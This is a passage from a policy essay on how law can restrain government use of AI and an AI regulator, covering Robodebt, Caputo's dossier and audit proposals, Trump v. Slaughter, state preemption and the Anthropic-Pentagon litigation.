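*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that many other governments have made similar mistakes. Accused people in these three countries could appeal, but an appeal usually corrected one person's debt while the agency went on accusing others. Challenging the rule itself took lawsuits on behalf of many people or a parliamentary inquiry.

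The cases count partly against Rozenshtein's view that human officials restrain the state. People designed all three programs and knew of complaints, and in Australia their own lawyers had raised doubts. Before automation, a shortage of staff had limited the damage more than anyone's conscience did. Australian officials then checked 20,000 cases a year, so they could not have wronged 433,000 people in four years.

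Modern AI might avoid some of these errors, for example by using payslips to identify casual work. But averaging was a single rule that a lawyer could explain to a judge, and once the government admitted it was unlawful, every debt based on it alone was invalid. A modern model might make fewer mistakes, but each for a different reason, so challenging them all in one lawsuit would be much harder.

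### What the 2026 federal inventory leaves out

The count of 3,611 federal AI uses comes from an inventory that agencies publish every year. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). Not all high-impact uses involve enforcement; the Veterans Affairs list, for example, includes a tool that summarizes medical records. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 170 of the Justice Department's AI uses and 86 of Homeland Security's support law enforcement.

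For high-impact systems, agencies must describe safeguards such as testing, monitoring and ways to appeal. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in operation. The safeguards may still exist, but outsiders can't tell. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, and other agencies leave out their national security uses, as Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) explains.

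The government has also narrowed the definition of a risky system. The Biden administration flagged AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, while the Trump administration flags only AI that is the "principal basis" for them. Brookings traced 32 uses that were no longer flagged in the second of the two inventories, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Michigan's experience is a reason to prefer the broader definition, since nearly half of the fraud findings there were wrong even when a person took part.

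There is still time to set better rules. Of the AI uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 percent were still in the pilot stage or earlier.

### Caputo's three proposals

Caputo, whose history of agencies focuses on how well outsiders can understand them, thinks AI could make government easier to oversee if the law required the right records. Caputo's plan has three parts, which apply at different points in a system's life.

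An agency would compile a "Model and System Dossier" before relying on an AI system to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system's task, its data, its error rates for different groups of people and the agency's attempts to make it fail. It would also name the officials responsible, explain how much freedom human reviewers have to disagree with the system, and disclose any limits the vendor places on outside inspection. More serious decisions would require more detail. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, so a person harmed by a decision could sue over defects in the dossier.

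When the agency later updated the system, Caputo's material-model-change trigger would require it to check whether the new version approved claims at a different rate than the old one, relied on different factors, treated some groups differently or had a new basic design. If the change was large enough, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effects. A change that in practice rewrote a rule would need the same procedure as amending the rule openly.

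If someone sued, the court would apply "deference to audit", asking whether the agency had tested and monitored the system to a set standard and obtained independent verification. If so, the court would presume that the technical side of the agency's decision was reasonable. If not, it would review the decision more skeptically. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw. Caputo would divide the auditing among units inside agencies, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and a central office for the most consequential systems.

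Robodebt is a good test of these proposals. An honest dossier would have disclosed the averaging in 2015, and a trial on a few hundred people's payslips would have exposed its errors. The rise from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week would have exceeded any sensible threshold for a new procedure, though officials might have argued that none was necessary because staff had sometimes used averages before. Officials who misled the Cabinet could also have written a misleading dossier, so the auditor would have needed the raw data. An auditor who looked only at accuracy might also have missed the legal problem, which was that the statute required actual fortnightly income.

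A court that defers to an audit will miss whatever the auditor missed, just as a court that deferred to the FAA on the 737 MAX would have missed what the FAA didn't know. Caputo also concedes that the plan works only if the cost of overseeing AI grows more slowly than the complexity of AI. Otherwise the dossier would just add paperwork. Audits of general-purpose models are still slow and expensive, so Congress could sensibly begin with systems used to accuse people or cut off their income.

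### Applying the law of delegation to AI regulators

An AI regulator might use AI to make policy as well as to find violations. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) proposes rules for delegating to AI, based on how Congress delegates to agencies. Officials would give a model a limited task and a clear principle to follow, keep the most important decisions for people, and require the model to give reasons and consider public comments.

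In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system could study the evidence and propose the threshold at which a developer must fully evaluate a model's risks, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. AI could similarly help a company decide where to send its limited number of safety testers, with a person approving any large shift. Caputo suggests that people might need to keep much closer control over decisions such as the military use of autonomous AI.

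The analogy is more useful for dividing up the work than for limiting power. Courts ask only that Congress give an agency an "intelligible principle", and they have accepted instructions as vague as regulating in the "public interest". An AI system with that instruction could do almost anything. Congress can also threaten an agency's budget or question its head in public, but neither would work on a model. A person must therefore answer for each decision and have time to think about it. An official who approves 500 proposals a day is not really deciding them. In a later article, Caputo suggests checking how fast reviewers work and how often they overrule the system, to identify officials who approve everything.

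### AI help for citizens and legislators, and who controls it

Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as any the government may use in that action. He suggests this right could extend the Administrative Procedure Act, the guarantee of due process or the right to a lawyer. Even a modest system could have explained the averaging to Robodebt's victims, found the relevant statute and drafted an appeal. Amodei's company sells such systems, so it would profit from the right, but the people who most need help usually can't afford a lawyer.

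Software as good as the agency's would not give people the agency's information. An agency has its own files and often those of other agencies, while someone accused over a job from six years ago may no longer have the payslips. The right would work much better if the agency also had a duty to hand over its evidence. The right would probably also add to the large number of AI-written claims that some courts and agencies already report.

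Congress could use AI to search the long records behind major rules. Caputo describes a tool that would let a legislator's staff ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate and how changing them would affect it. The tool could also alert members when an agency interprets a statute in a new way, years before a lawsuit raised the issue. It would help Congress supervise agencies only if members already wanted to do so.

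The companies a regulator oversees may also supply the AI it uses to oversee them. If Congress asks a developer's model to assess a bill that would restrict that developer, lawmakers have no easy way to know whether the answer is slanted. An agency that runs the software explaining its rules has a similar temptation to play down their costs or discourage appeals. Agencies already commonly rely on vendors. Brookings found that contractors had helped build 72 percent of the fully operational federal AI systems for which agencies reported who built them.

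The executive branch can also take a tool away. Anthropic's Claude appears 25 times in the inventory, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, but the administration has since ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. If an inspector general relied on the same contract as the agency under investigation, the president could end access for both with one order.

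Caputo recommends contracts that let the government inspect a system and switch suppliers, and publicly developed systems for the most sensitive work. Congress and the courts should also buy their tools with their own money, and put important questions to models from at least two developers. Models trained on similar data can make the same error, so their agreement would not prove an answer right. If the overseer ran a model with published weights on its own computers, neither the developer nor the president could alter it or shut it off from outside.

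### A penalty decided by a model

Suppose Congress passes a law like the FRONTIER Act, and the new regulator uses a model to check whether a developer has reported its safety incidents. The developer's logs contain 10,000 unusual events. The law required the developer to report 100 of them, and it reported none. The model correctly flags 95 of those 100 events, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900, or 99 events. The regulator has 194 apparent violations, and just over half are false, even though the model classified about 99 percent of all the events correctly. If the maximum penalty for a single day's delay is $1 million per violation, the total could reach $194 million, including $99 million for violations that never happened.

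The Attorney General would have to bring the case in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury, and the developer would probably claim the same right. Under Caputo's plan, the case might then proceed like this:

1. The regulator produces its dossier and shows that an independent auditor tested the model. The judge presumes that the system is technically sound.
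2. The developer finds the false-alarm rate in the dossier and points out that a sound system can still be wrong about half the events it flags. The presumption covers the system's design, so the government must still prove each violation.
3. The developer notices in the change log that the regulator updated the model after the audit, and that the number of flags then tripled. It argues that this was a material change and that the regulator gave no notice.
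4. If the vendor says the details are trade secrets, the judge lets the developer's experts see them under a confidentiality order.
5. The judge sends the flagged events back for people to examine and bars the regulator from using the updated model until it has met the notice requirement. The older version can stay in use, so enforcement doesn't stop.

The developer would probably still owe a large penalty for the real violations. It can defend itself because it has lawyers, engineers and its own copy of the logs, and because the government must win its case before it can collect.

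An unemployed worker facing a $3,000 claim has none of these advantages if the agency can seize a tax refund first. Congress could give the worker some of the same protection by barring agencies from collecting on an automated finding until a person has reviewed the evidence and, if the worker contests the finding, a judge or tribunal has ruled. The delay would make some money harder to recover. But under such a rule, Michigan workers who contested false accusations could have kept their wages and tax refunds while the agency looked for evidence.

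## Whether the checks that bound earlier agencies are still available

A hearing before the government collects a debt protects a worker only if the official deciding the case can rule against the agency without losing their own job. Many of these officials work in the executive branch. Since 2024, the Supreme Court and the Trump administration have changed who can fire them and how far judges must defer to them. Congress may therefore be unable to copy some checks from the older agencies, for reasons unrelated to AI.

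### Trump v. Slaughter

Beginning with the ICC in 1887, Congress often protected the heads of regulatory commissions from being fired without cause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five members with seven-year terms. By statute, the president could fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld the FTC's protection.

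In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that protecting FTC commissioners from removal violated the separation of powers. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed but cannot do so alone. Roberts reasoned that presidents can answer for their subordinates only if they can remove them, and that the first Congress accepted this in 1789 when it set up the first departments. *Humphrey's Executor* had avoided the problem by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts replied that an agency executes the law when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them.

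Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution has no general rule on firing officials, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies for well over a century. According to the ABA Journal, she called the majority's theory "half-baked" and predicted that "chaos will follow".

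The ruling covers only the FTC, but dozens of commissions have similar removal protections. Those protections now rest on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). One such commission is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created to separate the regulation of reactor safety from the promotion of nuclear power. Trump had already fired one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

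The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is the main exception. Trump had tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court refused to let him remove her while her lawsuit continued. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The majority also found her for-cause protection constitutional, because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept independent of the president. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should get this treatment. An AI commission could similarly argue that political interference would be harmful, but it has no founding-era predecessor to cite.

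### What an AI commission could still do

Sunstein suggested that a president could promise not to fire members of an AI commission without cause. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot turn that promise into law if the commission writes rules or punishes companies. Members could still deliberate, publish their disagreements and bring different expertise, but the president could replace them for how they voted.

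Congress could make such a replacement less useful by requiring quorums, which stop an agency from acting with too few members, and supermajority votes, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Suppose an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to suspend a model. If the president fired the two minority members, the other three could not suspend a model until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

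A supermajority rule would prevent abuse, but it would also let a president disable the commission by leaving seats empty. The National Labor Relations Board had no quorum for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of its members. A supermajority therefore makes more sense for suspending models than for collecting incident reports, which staff could do without a vote. Senate confirmation has also become more valuable because it is one of Congress's few remaining ways to influence who runs an agency. The July FRONTIER Act does not require it for the official who would run its program.

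Another option is to put the experts outside the executive branch. The Supreme Court left open that the president's removal power may not reach some offices there, such as legislative agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Congress could employ AI testers as it employs auditors at the Government Accountability Office. The testers could investigate and publish, but they could not order a developer to do anything, because the Court held in 1986 that Congress may not give the execution of a law to an official it can remove.

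*Slaughter* weakens the case for an AI regulator less than it might seem to, because advocates' favorite models are the FDA and the FAA, whose heads have no for-cause protection. The job security of ordinary officials may matter more than that of commissioners. The person who blocked thalidomide, for example, was a medical reviewer several levels below the head of the FDA.

### The civil service

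In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued a final rule that makes some career officials much easier to fire. The president can move jobs that influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, whose members cannot appeal a dismissal to an outside board. The office expected the category to cover about 50,000 people, or 2 percent of the federal workforce. Supporters argue that removing poor performers takes too long and that an elected government is entitled to have its policies carried out. An engineer who helps decide which AI models count as dangerous plainly influences policy, so the president could move that job into the category. Under the rule, agencies handle these employees' whistleblower complaints themselves, so the engineer might have to report an abuse to the people responsible for it.

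Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority in *Slaughter* used exceptionally broad language, which could give Trump direct control over almost all federal employees. The justices did not decide whether a president may personally fire lower officials. That question also affects administrative law judges, who hear disputes inside agencies and are among the people who would decide an accused worker's case.

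Inspectors general have even less security. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge found the firings unlawful that September but did not reinstate anyone, partly because the president could have given notice and fired them again. Congress can still create an inspector general for an AI agency, but it should assume that the president may remove, within a month, an inspector who embarrasses the White House.

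### Loper Bright and Jarkesy

Courts have gained power over agencies. In *Loper Bright* (2024), herring fishing companies objected to a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. The statute was unclear about who should pay. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. Judges may still learn from an agency's expertise, and they must respect a law that expressly leaves a definition to the agency. This makes the drafting of AI laws more important. If Congress requires developers to report "serious" incidents without saying who defines the word, a judge will define it, and officials may be unable to update that definition as the technology changes.

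*SEC v. Jarkesy*, decided a day earlier, limits agencies' power to punish. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of fraud, tried the case before its own judge and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to a jury because the case resembled a traditional fraud lawsuit. The ruling exempts cases involving "public rights", and the Court's examples include public benefits. The ruling therefore protects an AI developer facing a fine much more than someone at risk of losing a benefit such as a veteran's pension.

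### More restraint or less

Together, these changes weaken agencies against companies and give the president more control over agencies. They add restraint if the main concern is agency power, but not if it is the power of companies or the president.

The justices in the majority believe that *Slaughter* itself adds a check, because voters who cannot remove a commissioner can still punish a president who has no one else to blame. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, makes the same argument for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, and describes protected commissioners as having "no meaningful check on their power". That is overstated, since courts could overturn their decisions and Congress could cut their budgets. Roberts's better argument is that officials who don't answer to the president often end up answering to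 members of Congress. Members of the Atomic Energy Commission, for example, had for-cause protection and spent much of their time satisfying a joint committee that wanted more reactors.

Like the democratic case for controlling officials through AI, this argument is stronger for broad policy than for individual cases. Voters can do little when an official quietly delays one company's test results. A commissioner who could not be fired for objecting, or a career tester, had some chance of stopping that.

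Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried that the agencies' power had passed to the president. Congress had given commissions broad authority partly because the president did not fully control them. Gorsuch wants courts to respond by enforcing other limits, including jury trials and stricter rules on delegation. He expects that Congress would need enough votes to override a veto to take the power back, because few presidents would sign a bill giving up power they had just gained.

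Congress is in a better position with AI because it has not yet given an AI agency any power. It can assume from the start that the president will control the agency and delegate only the powers it would trust a president of either party to use. It could also provide that a power expires if a court strikes down the safeguard attached to it. The justices did not decide whether the FTC keeps all its powers if its commissioners lose their protection from removal, and such a clause would settle that question in advance for an AI agency.

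### The states

State officials do not depend on the president for their jobs, which makes state governments a natural substitute for a weakened civil service. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue over state AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list. It also called for a federal bill to replace state AI laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

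The order could not repeal any state law. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the states that have acted since have largely ignored the president's warning. The task force's argument that state laws interfere with interstate commerce resembles the one in *Wabash*, but it is now harder to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

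Congress, unlike the president, can override state laws, which is called preemption. A bill that Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in September 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for five years. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead have let states adopt stronger protections than its own, which made developers liable for harm from defective systems.

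A developer releases the same model in every state, so 50 different testing requirements could cost a lot without making anyone safer. A single national rule would avoid that cost. But if the rule replaces state law and federal officials stop enforcing it, states have no law of their own to enforce. In 2004 the Comptroller of the Currency exempted national banks from most state laws against predatory lending. States then had little power over those banks as risky mortgages spread, and Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010.

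The timing of preemption matters as well as its scope. Congress could avoid the gap that shippers faced after *Wabash* by keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement takes effect. It could also let state attorneys general enforce the federal rule, so that companies would have a single standard but its enforcement would not depend on one body.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tests whether courts still restrain a president who pressures a frontier developer. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the largely undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth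 up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed in early March.

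Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to AEI, a conservative think tank. At a hearing in July she said that the record had "gotten worse for the government", Fortune (2026) reported. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that an official wrote after both public announcements. The official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation, but the company showed that it had no access to them once the Pentagon had installed them. Two days after writing the memo, the official wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic's chief executive about a contract.

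The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, saw the case differently. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a two-judge majority that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain. The statute before that court defines a supply chain risk partly as the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. The majority held that neither word requires a bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply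 chain risk* (2026).

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Defense procurement law, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does Anthropic fit its definition of a risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The dispute was over contract terms, not speech |
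| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Claim rejected |

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) is the source for the free-speech holding in Washington. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

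The government's concern about relying on Anthropic is reasonable. A Pentagon official said that the company had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the military called for permission in real time, which would be a poor arrangement in combat. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by buying from someone else, as Lin said it was free to do. It did not need to stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

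So far, courts have restrained the broadest penalties and allowed a narrower one. Lin's first order came 27 days after the president's announcement, far faster than the courts moved in the early railroad cases. Her August ruling was still in effect when the Washington court ruled. But that court had refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, so the Pentagon's exclusion stayed in force. Other companies now know that refusing the Pentagon's terms can lead to the same label. Anthropic made this argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

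The case also shows that *Loper Bright* offers limited protection. The Washington judges interpreted the statute themselves, and two of the three read it broadly. They then deferred to the Pentagon on the danger to national security, which *Loper Bright* does not forbid.

Anthropic had unusual advantages. It could pay for two lawsuits at once, and its supporters in Washington included employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, and retired military officers. It knew more about its models than the government did, so it could disprove the claim that it might tamper with them. Trump and Hegseth had also announced their motives on social media. A more discreet official could have let the contract lapse and quietly told other agencies to do the same, which would have left a judge with much less evidence.

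### Laws that work without a cooperative president

Asterisk's essay on AI policy applies the engineering principle of graceful degradation to government. Under this principle, a system is designed to keep working when a part fails, as an airliner can still land after losing an engine. The essay warns against laws that work only if the executive branch wants them to. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, lasted less than a week into Trump's second term. A statute is harder to undo, but officials can still decline to enforce it.

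One solution is a deadline after which someone else may act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, would let a worker go to court if the Labor Department had not decided the worker's complaint within 180 days. A hostile department could still reject the complaint on day 179 with little explanation, but it would then have to take a public position, which it could avoid by ignoring the complaint.

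Environmental law has used this approach since 1970. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case in court. They can also sue the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to do something the act requires. AI would be harder to police this way because plaintiffs in federal court must show that they have suffered or will soon suffer an injury, and few people could show that about a catastrophe that has not happened. Companies would probably also cite *Slaughter* and argue that private citizens may not exercise executive power. Suits by people an AI system has already harmed, like those the CLAIM Act would allow, avoid both problems.

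A second kind of deadline, which lawyers call a hammer, changes the rules automatically if an agency misses it. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed the last deadline, in May 1990, companies would no longer be allowed to bury the remaining kinds of untreated waste. Companies that would normally have welcomed a delay now needed the agency to finish, and it issued the last standards on the day of the deadline.

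When an agency fails to act, the default can also favor the company. Under the 1938 drug law, a new medicine could go on sale if the FDA missed its 60-day deadline. Frances Kelsey held off thalidomide by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. If she had been ill, or if a president could have had her moved to another job, and the FDA had let the deadline pass, the drug would have become legal to sell.

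An AI law could include a hammer provision requiring every large developer to follow the strictest state audit law if the Commerce Department had not issued its own audit rules within a year, and to keep following it until the department did. Developers would have a reason to press a reluctant administration to act. The essay in Asterisk concedes that spreading authority can also slow an administration with good policies, and that some state experiments will fail.

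Emergency orders are harder to design this way. Congress could let any state attorney general ask one designated federal court for a temporary order if the Secretary of Commerce ignored a private verifier's report of an imminent catastrophe for, say, three days. Using a single court would prevent 50 attorneys general from issuing conflicting orders about the same model. The judge would need to see the verifier's evidence, including anything classified, on the day of the request, so the statute would have to require the verifier to send the court a copy when it first reported to the Secretary.
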